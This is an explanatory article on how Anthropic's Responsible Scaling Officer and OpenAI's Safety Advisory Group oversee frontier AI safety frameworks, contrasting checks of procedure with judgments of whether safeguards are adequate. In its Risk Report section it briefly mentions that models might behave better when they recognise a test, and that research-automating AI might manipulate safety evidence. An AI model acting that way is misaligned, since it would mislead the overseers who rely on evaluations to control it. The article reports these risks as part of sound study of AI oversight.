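# Officers who oversee frontier AI safety frameworks: do they verify procedure or judge whether safeguards are enough?

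## Safety frameworks and the two questions an overseer can ask

A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which a developer of the most capable AI models sets out which severe dangers it tests those models for and what it does when the tests find them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar documents, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by Williams and Freund, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on them. The dangers Anthropic (2023) had in mind were thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, caused directly by a model and impossible without it.

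Companies write these frameworks and mostly apply them themselves, so someone inside each company has to make sure it keeps its commitments. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy and approves releases. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group, a committee that reviews safeguards and advises the company's leadership. People in these roles can ask whether the company did what the framework requires, and whether what it did was enough. The answers can differ, and finding them takes different skills.

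### From test to release

Every framework uses the terms "capability threshold" and "safeguards". A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability in a model that calls for stronger safeguards. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons. Safeguards are the measures that reduce the danger: filters that block misuse, monitoring, and security for the model's weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copied the weights could run the model.

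The order of the steps is easiest to follow in the second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which took effect that October. Staff first did a preliminary check of whether a model was notably more capable than the last one they had tested in full. This meant either a fourfold rise in "effective compute" or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and prompting. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more hardware, so doubling the efficiency of the training method counts the same as doubling the number of chips.

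A model that met either condition went on to full testing. Staff had to map how an attacker might use it. They also had to test versions without safety training, because refusals hide what a model can do. They had to try about as hard as a realistic attacker would, and to forecast informally whether further work on the model would change the results.

Anthropic then required itself to make a positive case that the model was far enough below the threshold. If it could not, it had to treat the model as though it had crossed the threshold and move to stricter safeguards called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). Under ASL-3, the company needed evidence from red-teaming, in which experts deliberately attack the system, that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to consistently get seriously dangerous help from it. It also needed security good enough to stop most thieves, though not a state that targeted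 Anthropic specifically.

Staff described the tests in a Capability Report and, where the stricter rules applied, the protections in a Safeguards Report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer used these reports to make the final decision. Before release, they had to share the decision and the reports with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect most of the board. Models released together could have different safeguards. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 under the older ASL-2 safeguards (Anthropic, 2025).

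Anthropic's reports are now less closely tied to individual releases. Under the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months, and adds a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those already analysed. It still tests models against thresholds, and the same two people still approve the report.

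### Did it happen, and was it enough?

Procedural verification means checking that the steps a framework requires took place as written. An officer uses dates, documents and signatures to confirm that the tests ran, that someone wrote the report, and that the right people signed it before launch. Adequacy judgment means deciding whether the tests were good enough and whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough. This requires assessing the content of the documents, which takes knowledge of how models behave and what attackers can do.

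Anthropic's policies have separated procedure from substance from the start. The 2023 version distinguished the procedural commitments meant to make the system trustworthy from what had to be "substantively" true of Anthropic's models and security. In its example, a promise to carry out red-teaming is procedural, while red-teamers trying and failing to get catastrophic help from the model is substantive. In the 2026 version, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide on the "adequacy" of the risk assessment. An outside reviewer checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, and Anthropic limits that review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

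A release can follow the required procedure without having adequate safeguards, or the reverse. Suppose a company runs all its biology tests on schedule, files the report and collects the signatures. But its testers ask the model each question only once, in plain wording, while a patient attacker would try fifty different wordings. The model scores below the threshold, so the company releases it with ordinary safeguards. A reviewer who checks only whether the company followed its rules would find nothing wrong, even though the release is dangerous.

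Suppose the tests are excellent and the safeguards are stronger than the model needs, but the company launches before sending the report to the board. This clearly breaches the framework, though it doesn't make the model more dangerous. The breach still matters because the board gets the report so that someone can object, and a company that skips this step when the results are good may well have lost the habit by the time they are bad.

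### Anthropic's review of its first year

The two questions can overlap in practice. When Anthropic released the second version of its policy in October 2024, it also reviewed its compliance with the first. Anthropic (2026) lists four ways in which it fell short of the letter of its rules and says that each posed minimal risk. A clerk with a checklist could identify the late tests, but assessing the missing elicitation techniques and the unproven safety buffer required an expert. The changed test involved both questions, because a clerk could see that it had changed but an expert had to judge whether the change mattered.

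Anthropic's 2023 policy called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute and also every three months, since better prompting and tools can give a model new abilities without further training. Anthropic finished its most recent round three days after the three-month deadline. An overseer could have caught this by checking the dates, but would have needed to understand the tests to judge Anthropic's reasons. Anthropic said its teams had used the extra days to get more out of the model, which improved the tests. It then extended the interval to six months, on the grounds that the three-month schedule had pushed teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly. If that is right, strictly enforcing the deadline would have made the tests punctual but worse.

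The 2023 policy set a threshold of 50% success on a list of tasks to detect early signs that a model could copy itself and survive on its own. An appendix described five of the tasks, but Anthropic ran different ones. The board had to approve any change to the policy after consultation with the Trust, and no such change had been made. Anyone comparing the two lists would have found the mismatch in minutes.

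It is harder to say whether this was a breach. Anthropic had called the five tasks "placeholders" and had written that they would almost certainly change, so the rule could mean those five tasks or any tasks of that kind and difficulty. Participants in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, argued over this wording. One critic accused the company of treating the threshold as a mere warning line, then apologised after another participant went through the text clause by clause. Even a procedural check can therefore depend on interpretation, and somebody needs the authority to interpret. The 2024 version gave that authority to the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive. Judging whether the new tasks were as good a test as the old ones also required expertise. Anthropic believed the new ones were better.

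In 2023, Anthropic committed to testing its models with close to its best methods for elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability. Some of its tests lacked two basic methods. In best-of-N sampling, testers have the model answer many times and keep the best answer. In chain-of-thought prompting, they have it write out its reasoning before it answers. Without these methods, a model looks weaker than it is, and underestimating a model's ability is more dangerous than overestimating it.

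A checklist could have caught this if someone had put those two techniques on it. The policy named fine-tuning, prompt engineering and a few other broad categories, so someone checking procedure could honestly have ticked "prompt engineering" despite the gap. These methods also change quickly, so an expert has to write the list and keep updating it. Anthropic responded by starting to track such gaps systematically, so procedural checks can handle part of the problem.

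The company's own accounts differ on how much the omission mattered. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) said that standard techniques might have brought out "slightly better" performance. On its updates page, the company rated the risk of substantial under-elicitation as low. But in the forum discussion, a member of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, whose work includes challenging the company's own safety claims, wrote that there had been "significant under-elicitation", though the models were so far from the thresholds that better methods would have been unlikely to push them over. All three statements support the same decision, but they describe testing of different quality. The report did disclose its limitations, so a reviewer who checked only for that disclosure would have missed the difference.

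**The safety buffer.** Anthropic designed its tests to trip before a model was actually dangerous. The gap was supposed to be a factor of six in effective compute. If a model falls just short of tripping the tests, the next round comes after at most a fourfold increase in effective compute. That leaves a margin of at least 6/4 = 1.5 before the level of real concern, so training can go on while the tests run.

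In one domain, which Anthropic did not name, the tests were not explicitly designed to establish the sixfold buffer. The company explained that nobody could yet predict such a buffer with confidence, and that it had relied on observation and rough forecasts. An officer who checked only procedure would have correctly recorded that proof of the buffer was missing, but that record would be nearly useless because it would look the same whether the testers had been careless or the science did not exist. It took an expert to determine which was true and to ask what had replaced the missing proof.

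A checklist would miss that the fourfold testing interval is safe only if the buffer is larger than fourfold. In the 2024 version, Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure for the buffer as beyond the current science and kept the fourfold interval, with informal forecasts to cover the difference. That may have been sensible, but it removed the calculation that had justified the interval and made its safety depend on somebody's judgment.

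Anthropic's finding of minimal risk was an adequacy judgment of its own work. It was plausible mainly because the models of 2024 were so far from the thresholds that sloppy measurement could hardly have changed the answer. By February 2026 that margin had narrowed, and Anthropic wrote on the same updates page that ruling out one of its thresholds for automated AI research had become increasingly difficult and took more subjective assessments than it would like. The same omission in a test is a much bigger problem when the model is close to a threshold.

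The company concluded from the review that its policy needed more flexibility and that it needed a better process for tracking compliance. The more flexible 2024 version replaced tests fixed in advance with a reasoned case that a model was far enough below each threshold. When tracking compliance, a clerk can confirm that this case exists, but someone else has to judge whether it is any good.

### Where the two jobs sit in a company

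*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) applies the three lines model, which banks and other large companies use to divide up risk management, to AI developers. The first line is the people who build the product and manage its risks from day to day, which at an AI company means the research leads and the executives above them. The second line helps and challenges the first. The third line is internal audit, which is independent of management and reports to the board. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) argues that frontier developers should set one up. Schuett places both compliance and risk management in the second line. A compliance team mostly asks whether the company is following its rules, which is procedural verification, while a risk team asks whether the remaining danger is acceptable, which is adequacy judgment. The model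 therefore covers both questions and keeps them distinct, though a small company could still assign both to one person. In a 2015 survey, 75% of the internal audit professionals who knew the model said their organisation followed it, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. Critics of its record in banking say that second-line staff sit too close to the people who earn the profits and often lack the expertise to challenge them. A lack of expertise harms the risk function more, since a compliance officer can find a missed deadline without knowing how to draw out a language model's full capabilities.

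## What Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer decides

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is responsible for verifying procedure and, together with the chief executive, for judging whether safeguards are enough. The post has gone to co-founders who also hold other senior jobs. Anthropic announced that Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, took over the post from Sam McCandlish, its chief technology officer, in October 2024.

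The officer's powers come from the RSP, whose latest version appears to be 3.4, in force since July 8, 2026. Chief executive Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes further voluntary steps that Anthropic hopes "to formalize over time". For example, the company now works with outside assessors who have access much like an employee's. The officer's current list of duties predates these steps.

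### The six duties

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy makes the officer responsible for implementing the policy. It lists six duties, though the officer may have others, and only two of the six are mainly verification.

One of the officer's duties is to review major contracts for consistency with the policy. If a cloud company sells access to Claude through its own service, for example, the officer can check whether the contract obliges the company to run the required misuse filters. Anthropic already required such a check in 2023, when partners had to accept "the same or similar" safety measures, but it named nobody to carry it out. Until February 2026 the officer's reviews covered only deployment partnerships, which are now just one example of the contracts reviewed.

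The officer also handles reports that someone may have broken the policy. This is mostly verification too, such as finding out whether a test ran or a signature is missing. But if a report proves true, an expert has to judge how dangerous the lapse was.

When approving decisions to develop or deploy a model, the officer judges whether its safeguards are adequate. The officer bases this judgment on the company's risk assessments, and so has to decide whether to believe them. Because development includes training, the officer could in principle object to a training run long before there is a product to release.

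Overseeing implementation is ordinary management, such as assigning work, chasing deadlines and finding people. The officer has to judge adequacy, though, when deciding whether the resources are "sufficient". In 2025 Anthropic expected its ASL-3 security standard to take up roughly 5–10% of employees, so an officer could have compared the share of staff working on security with that range. Anthropic's current governance rules contain no such figure.

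Proposing changes to the policy can also involve judging adequacy, even though the board has the final say, because a change can settle a question of adequacy in advance. Anthropic can reach one of its thresholds, for AI that speeds up AI research, if AI plausibly accounts for much of a doubling in the rate of progress. Doubling the rate squares the yearly gain, so if a normal year brings a ninefold gain in effective compute, a year at double speed brings an 81-fold gain.

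In July 2026 Anthropic added that steady or slowing progress does not count as crossing the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools. It reasoned that if AI is only offsetting a slowdown that has other causes, the trend may well continue without accelerating, and it wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement. That view of the danger is defensible, but the change removes one way of crossing the threshold, and the chief executive and the officer are the people who propose such changes.

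The officer's duty to make "judgment calls" about what the policy means and how it applies is the hardest to classify. In February 2026, Anthropic defined the research threshold in terms of AI that could compress two years of progress into one. Readers noticed that this could mean doubling the pace at which models improve or doubling the output of researchers, and twice the research effort does not necessarily produce twice the progress. In April, Anthropic explained that it meant the pace. For the five weeks in between, the choice belonged to the officer, and a model might have crossed the threshold on one reading but not the other. This kind of interpretation is close to judging whether safeguards are adequate, because it determines when the stricter expectations apply.

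### From checking to judging

Anthropic has rewritten the officer's duties twice, in October 2024 and February 2026. The change log lists no change to those duties in versions 2.1 and 2.2, so the wording of 2.2 can be used for all three versions in force between those dates.

| Version | What the officer is responsible for | What the officer judges with the chief executive | What reaches the board |
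|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Seeing that Anthropic's commitments are "executed properly" | Nothing that the policy names | The officer's quarterly report on implementation, which also goes to the trust |
| 2.0 to 2.2 (from October 2024) | "Reducing catastrophic risk", mainly through the policy's design and implementation | Whether a model is far enough below a threshold, and whether safeguards meet the required standard | Each decision to deploy, with the reports behind it, before Anthropic goes ahead |
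| 3.0 to 3.4 (from February 2026) | Implementing the policy | Whether the risk assessment is adequate, and the development and deployment plans that follow from it | Each Risk Report, promptly after the two approve it |

In 2023, the Responsible Scaling Officer's job was to check procedure, and Williams and Freund count the post among the procedural commitments in Anthropic's first policy. Fixed tests were supposed to determine whether a model was dangerous. If a model tripped one, Anthropic had to pause training unless stricter protections were already in place, and staff had to work out whether the test had been too cautious. If it had, they could write a new one, but the board had to approve the change before training resumed. If a model had already gone past the next danger level, a group would decide whether to delete the weights. Anthropic's plan named the chief executive and the head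 of information security, among others, as members of that group, but not the Responsible Scaling Officer.

Version 2.0 gave the chief executive and the officer the power to judge whether safeguards were adequate, because it replaced the fixed tests with a reasoned case that someone had to rule on. Acting alone, the officer could order full testing of a model that the preliminary check had let through. If a model came out just below a threshold, the officer could also limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until the stricter safeguards were ready. Together, the officer and the chief executive could approve temporary substitutes for missing safeguards, such as switching to a weaker model for dangerous subjects.

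The judgment became broader in February 2026. Under version 2.2, the chief executive and the officer had to determine whether Anthropic met the ASL-3 standard, which consisted of seven criteria for deployment and four for security. Anthropic has since dropped such lists for future models because it considers them too rigid. The two now judge an overall assessment, which includes an explanation of whether a model's benefits justify the remaining risk. Anthropic still promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3 against the use of its models for chemical and biological weapons.

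The officer has more discretion under version 3.4 than under version 2.2, but may have less leverage. Under version 2.2, if Anthropic could not show that its safeguards met the standard, it had to restrict the model, and in the extreme case withdraw it or delete its weights. An officer who refused approval could cite that rule. Under version 3.4, Anthropic commits to delay in only two situations. In one, it has clear evidence that it is alone in approaching a highly capable model. In the other, it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make a strong case for safety, and it has not yet matched them. Anthropic can still pause at any other time, but an officer who wants it to must persuade the company that a pause is justified. The officer also lost the powers to order tests and slow training when the fourfold rule that included them was removed.

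The officer's direct reporting to the board has also weakened. In 2023 the officer had to report to the board and the trust every quarter, "explicitly noting any deficiencies", and sooner if something serious went wrong. Version 2.2 still required the officer to notify the board of dangerous breaches. Under version 3.4, the company as a whole updates the board on breaches and briefs the trust, and the officer's only specified communication with either body is one that the officer shares with the chief executive. The officer can still approach a director privately, but an unscheduled call is harder to make because it would look like an accusation against the chief executive, whereas a director who gets a report every quarter reads bad news as routine.

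### How Anthropic approves a Risk Report

Anthropic's subject experts write the draft. For each danger they cover, they analyse the risk that remains after safeguards and discuss whether the company has crossed the relevant threshold. They then assess the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) illustrates what the officer has to judge. Its argument about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developers did not intend, has eight main claims. One is that the models are very unlikely to have a severe and pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has failed to detect. Anthropic bases this claim on experience with earlier models, experience with adversarially designed training, the way it trained these particular models, and an assessment of their alignment. Each of these alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

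Four moderately reassuring findings can be strongly reassuring together if they are independent, but much less so if the same flaw affects several of them. For instance, models might recognise when they are being tested and behave better, a possibility Anthropic lists among the limitations of its assessment. A clerk can confirm that the report contains all eight claims and a section on limitations, but the officer has to decide whether "very unlikely" is right. This judgement matters a great deal because Anthropic rates its safeguards as only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such a misalignment exists.

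Colleagues criticise the report before the final decision. In version 3.0, Anthropic required "separate internal reviewers" to look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. In version 3.4, it promises to "solicit" comprehensive feedback on the same points, but no longer requires the reviewers to be separate. It also makes clear that it may use their comments to improve the report. Anthropic usually asks trusted outside experts for comments too.

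Separate critics matter because the officer is not fully independent of the drafting. The officer is responsible for implementing the policy, and producing Risk Reports is a large part of that, so a weak report reflects badly on the person who has to decide whether it is weak. In the three lines model, the risk team challenges other people's work, but here the officer is also partly responsible for the work.

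The August report also includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, of the misalignment assessment. Claude may well notice errors that people miss, but it cannot replace a separate human reviewer when its own trustworthiness is at issue. In the policy, Anthropic similarly expects that AI systems able to automate research might do much of the analysis behind risk assessments and might be able to manipulate the evidence, and it calls for "very high evidentiary standards" in that case.

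The report then goes to the chief executive and the officer, with the criticism attached. They make the "ultimate determination regarding the adequacy of the risk assessment" and of any plans that follow from it. After approving the report, they promptly send it, their decision and the internal feedback to the board and the trust. Directors and trustees can therefore see which objections the two overruled, but only after the decision. At least 200 employees also receive the complete report, and all other staff with regular clearance get a version with minimal redactions. Under version 3.0, everyone with regular clearance got the complete report. Anthropic said it made the change because some information is sensitive and the company has grown.

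These steps apply to the Risk Reports, not every launch. Anthropic has not specified the same sequence of drafting, criticism and joint approval for the separate analysis it publishes when it releases a significantly more capable model between reports. The officer's authority over such a release comes from the general duty to approve deployments. Anthropic can also start using a new model internally between reports, but it must explain in its next report how it made the decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable. The August report has a section on a review before internal deployment, so some check does take place in advance.

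The board and the trust must themselves approve a Risk Report if a "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. Such an analysis argues that a company's models add little danger because other companies' models already pose it. By this reasoning, withholding Claude would protect nobody if a terrorist could get the same help from a rival's chatbot. Anthropic rejected the argument in 2023, writing in a footnote that the dangers of other companies' language models did not make it acceptable for its own to pose them. By 2025 it had accepted that it might lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones. It described this as a possible policy change that would need the board's approval, with the trust only advising.

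Since February 2026 Anthropic has been able to use the argument in a Risk Report without changing the policy. It then has to compare its safeguards with those of its competitors, where it can, and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. The trust, which used to give advice, now has a vote. However, the board and the trust vote only if the argument plays a "major role", and Anthropic does not say who decides whether it does. If this counts as a question of how the policy applies, the decision falls to the officer, who would then control whether the vote happens. The drafters could compare Claude with its rivals throughout a report and still maintain that their conclusion rested on the absolute level of risk.

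### When the chief executive and the officer disagree

Anthropic has not written down what happens if its two decision-makers disagree. Version 3.4 has no tie-break, no rule that sends the dispute to the board, and no requirement to record a dissent. Version 2.2 had none of these either.

The wording suggests that the officer and the chief executive must both approve a Risk Report, because Anthropic joins them with "and". It uses "or" where one opinion is enough. For example, a published report counts as significantly redacted, which is one of the conditions for compulsory outside review, if the officer, the chief executive, the board or the trust judges it so. Approving deployment decisions is also one of the officer's own duties, separate from the joint ruling on a report. On this reading, the officer can stop a release by refusing to approve it.

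The chief executive may still have more power than the officer. Anthropic describes the officer as "a designated member of staff" but does not say who chooses that person, or whether the chief executive can replace them after a refusal. The board and the trust might not learn about the dispute, since the two officials have to share their decision only after they have approved a report. An officer who wanted to raise it with them would have to do so without a rule that provides for it.

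If both signatures are necessary, a deadlock would keep a new model unreleased. But a model already on the market could stay there while Anthropic missed the deadline for its next report, so the visible result of a serious dispute about safety would be a late document. Version 2.2 had a safer default. If the two people who had to accept the case for the safeguards could not agree, Anthropic could hardly have claimed to have made that case, and would have had to restrict the model.

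It is also unclear who would decide what the rule means. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would resolve unintentional ambiguities in the policy by following the judgment of the officer "or" the chief executive, which didn't help if the two disagreed. Version 3.4 gives the officer the power to interpret the policy and does not mention the chief executive. An officer could therefore declare that both signatures are necessary, but this would mean ruling on the extent of the officer's own authority, and a chief executive could reasonably object. One sentence in the policy would fix the problem, but Anthropic has issued four revisions since February 2026 without adding it.

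### Reporting a breach

Anthropic's staff can report suspected breaches of its policy, anonymously if they prefer. The company promised such a channel in 2023 as part of its preparations for ASL-3, and from October 2024 the policy directed reports to the officer. Anthropic published the detailed rules only in December 2025. AIWI, which campaigns for AI companies to publish such rules, says in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) that Anthropic used an outside company's tool, NAVEX, to take anonymous reports. The rules seemed to let some research partners use the channel as well as employees and directors.

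Complaints about the officer need to go to someone else. Version 2.2 called for a way to send them to one or more members of the board. Under the rules Anthropic published in December 2025, they went to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. She was a director, but she was also an executive and the sister of the chief executive, with whom the officer makes the main decisions. An employee who thought the officer had given in to the chief executive might well have hesitated to tell her.

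Anthropic widened the choice of recipients for staff reports in February 2026. Under version 3.0, staff have more than one possible recipient for any report, including at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint concerns the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic published revised detailed rules to match in March, adding a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation.

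This is an improvement, but a director can also be an executive, and the chief executive himself sits on the board. Version 3.4 has no equivalent rule for complaints about him. An employee complaining about a decision that he and the officer made together would want to send the complaint to a director who works for neither of them, but the rules do not guarantee that.

The officer also has a conflict of interest in ordinary cases. A report that a team skipped a required test also reflects on how well the officer has overseen that team. Someone has to decide whether it counts as a complaint about the officer's conduct, and interpreting the policy is the officer's job. Employees can send the report to another executive from the start, which reduces the conflict.

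Anthropic has also changed how it handles reports. It must investigate promptly, correct any problems it finds and document the result. It updates the board every quarter on all reports, whether or not the investigation confirmed them. Under version 2.2 the officer told the board about substantial cases and overall trends, so the board might not have heard about a report the officer wrongly dismissed. The directors now have a chance to notice such a mistake. In 2025 Anthropic also promised to release information periodically to the public about internal reports of possible breaches, but under version 3.4 it says only that it may give public notice of a confirmed breach with a material safety risk.

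Anthropic forbids retaliation against people who report, but the record in other industries gives employees reason for caution. AIWI cites figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. In 75% of its successful whistleblower cases in 2021, the person had first reported inside the company, and 95% of the retaliation cases it documented involved people who had done so. Some of that difference is expected, because an employer cannot easily punish someone who went straight to the regulator without its knowledge. But it suggests that the anonymous reporting tool matters more than the promise not to retaliate. Anonymity protects people less when only three or four of them could have known what the report contains, as is likely with closely guarded research.

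The channel also covers only breaches of the policy. An employee who thinks a Risk Report badly underestimates a danger has no violation to report if Anthropic followed every step in producing it. In a footnote to version 2.2, Anthropic promised separate ways for staff to raise any issue, including the overall level of risk from its models. Version 3.4 does not repeat the promise. The employee can still object during the internal review, and the objection then goes to the chief executive and the officer, who decide whether the assessment is adequate.

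## Comparable posts at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other developers

OpenAI divides the work that Anthropic gives its Responsible Scaling Officer among a technical manager, a staff committee, the chief executive and a board committee. The staff committee, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), comes closest to the officer's role. It oversees compliance with the company's framework and judges whether safeguards are enough, but it can only make recommendations about releases, and the chief executive or a designee decides.

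The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets rules for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each danger has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High when it significantly increases an existing danger, for example by giving someone with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. It reaches Critical when it creates a new kind of danger, for example by enabling an expert to develop a new agent in the same class as anthrax or smallpox. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model needs them during development as well.

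In August 2026, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* to revise the framework. It was still applying the 2025 thresholds on September 1, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to reach the Critical threshold, for cybersecurity.

### The Head of Preparedness

At OpenAI, the Head of Preparedness leads the technical side of the framework. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025) describes the job listing, which offered a base salary of $550,000 plus equity after a period without a permanent Head. The Head develops threat models (accounts of how someone could use a model to cause severe harm), runs the capability tests, sets risk thresholds and determines when a model needs more safeguards or a restricted release. The Head is part of the Safety Systems organisation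 and works with the research, policy and product teams.

On this description, the Head judges adequacy. But the framework does not mention the post, and the SAG approves the threat models and assesses the safeguards. The Head's influence comes mostly from preparing the evidence. OpenAI runs automated tests on every model the framework covers, with scores set in advance that indicate a model may have reached a threshold. It can add slower "deep dives", such as attacks by human experts or laboratory studies. Staff compile the automated results into a Capabilities Report for the SAG. The SAG can ask for a deep dive if it wants more evidence, but first it has to notice that something is missing from a report other people wrote.

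Naming a manager makes it fairly clear who is responsible for the tests. If the biology tests miss a dangerous ability because nobody tried hard enough to draw it out, the Head has to explain why. But the Head can't be held accountable for the release, since the framework gives the Head no vote on it.

### How the Safety Advisory Group judges safeguards

The SAG is a group of OpenAI safety leaders from across the company. It starts with the Capabilities Report and can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for more research. The group considers the fixed scores, but they don't determine its decision, because it also weighs how reliable the tests were.

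If a model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI staff write a Safeguards Report. OpenAI expects the report to cover how severe harm could happen, the safeguards against each path to harm, how well those safeguards work, the remaining risk and any notable limitations. The Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It can recommend release, request more testing, or find the protections insufficient and recommend further safeguards or different release conditions.

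OpenAI puts no number on "sufficiently", but it does set a measure of effectiveness and a passing mark for each safeguard. Suppose staff decide that a model's refusals on biological weapons pass if expert attackers need at least 100 hours to find a way past them. Anyone can check whether the attackers took that long, but the SAG has to judge whether 100 hours is enough, whether the hired experts resemble the people OpenAI is worried about, and whether monitoring would catch someone who got through. If it accepts the passing mark without asking these questions, it is only checking procedure, and whoever chose the mark has decided whether the safeguard is adequate.

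Two of OpenAI's instructions to the SAG could make it more lenient. The first is to recommend measures that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This is sensible when two measures work equally well, but the group often won't know whether they do, and the instruction then favours the one that delays a product less. The second is to consider the risk that other companies' models already pose. OpenAI treats this as an ordinary part of judging whether safeguards are sufficient, whereas Anthropic's board and trust have to approve a Risk Report in which it plays a major role.

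OpenAI must meet stricter conditions to lower its required safeguards in response to a rival releasing a dangerous model without comparable ones. It must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, find that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. The public announcement lets outsiders object, but the framework does not require a separate board vote.

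### Who decides and who can overrule

All the SAG's recommendations on safeguards go to OpenAI's leadership, defined as the chief executive or a designated person. Leadership makes every final decision, including whether to accept the risk that remains. It can also decide without the SAG taking part, and OpenAI states that the group cannot "filibuster". OpenAI's rules therefore clearly favour the chief executive in a disagreement, whereas Anthropic has not written down what happens when its officer and chief executive disagree.

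Leadership also appoints the SAG's members and its chair. Members serve for one year, and leadership may reappoint them. The chair makes any final decision the group needs, so the group can still decide when its members are split. OpenAI expects the post of chair to rotate. Rotation brings in new people, but one-year terms also make it easy for leadership to drop a difficult member by not reappointing them. Members who want another term may therefore hesitate to disagree with leadership.

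A committee also spreads responsibility. If a release goes badly, each member who recommended it can blame the others, and a member with doubts about the biology may assume that a more expert colleague has checked it. The chair's final say reduces this problem, since there is one person to ask. OpenAI documents the SAG's decision and reasoning, and employees can request a summary of the recommendation, subject to limits on very sensitive information. The framework has no rule on recording individual votes or dissents.

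OpenAI's arrangement does make it clear who accepted the remaining risk, because the chief executive or the designated person accepts it alone, whereas Anthropic's officer and chief executive sign together and can each rely on the other's approval. Overruling the SAG also means going against written advice. That should be uncomfortable, but the person responsible also has the strongest commercial reason to go ahead.

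The board can reverse that person's decisions or order a different course, and its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can review the decisions and demand reports. OpenAI made the committee an independent oversight body in September 2024, with the computer scientist Zico Kolter as chair, according to *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). The committee now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company.

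Some evidence suggests that the committee uses its power. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that scrutinises OpenAI's restructuring, quotes Kolter's testimony in the trial between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Kolter said the committee had twice formally requested model delays, and had on many other occasions asked for information or more data before its final review. Two formal requests are few compared with the number of models OpenAI has released, but requests for more data may also delay releases.

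Besides advising, the SAG approves threat models and makes the final decision on whether the framework covers a particular model. The second power is important because a model outside the framework needs no Capabilities Report. But the group has less authority to interpret the rules than Anthropic's officer does, and the Astra case shows where broader authority would have helped.

For Critical models, OpenAI requires a halt to development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In August 2026 OpenAI reported that Astra might be at that level. Some training and testing of the model continued where it met the company's strictest security requirements, while a significant number of other tasks stayed paused. That could satisfy the rule if those requirements amounted to the Critical standard, or if the possibility that a model is Critical was not enough to trigger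 a halt. Either reading is arguable, and the framework doesn't appoint anyone to choose between them.

### Who checks that OpenAI followed its rules

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the SAG and the leader of the safety organisation oversee the framework's design and implementation as well as "adherence" to it, so they are partly checking their own work. Any employee can report a possible violation through the company's general channel for raising concerns. OpenAI promises to investigate but does not name an officer who must do so.

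A second OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It adds ongoing legal and compliance reviews to ensure that the people managing risk follow the framework. Lawyers and compliance staff are a natural choice for checking procedure, and they are further from the testing than the SAG is. OpenAI does not make any one post responsible for the result of these reviews.

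The legal framework sets much lower thresholds for harm. It covers foreseeable risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident, whereas the Preparedness Framework covers thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The legal framework also covers harmful manipulation, which OpenAI removed from the Preparedness Framework in 2025. A release could therefore comply with one framework and breach the other, so someone has to track both.

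The SAG's recommendations also feed into the legal framework. OpenAI has to document why a model's risks are acceptable and, where it can foresee them, the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The second requirement is useful because it turns part of an adequacy judgment into something a compliance officer can check later. For example, if the justification assumes that a model has no access to laboratory equipment, the officer only needs to find out whether that is still true.

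The SAG, the Head of Preparedness, the chief compliance officer and several other executives may propose updates to the legal framework, but the legal department oversees the process and determines which updates the framework needs to remain "adequate for its purpose". OpenAI assesses the framework's adequacy at least once a year. Material changes go to the SSC and to the board of OpenAI Ireland, the subsidiary responsible for EU compliance, whose directors oversee these risks for EU purposes.

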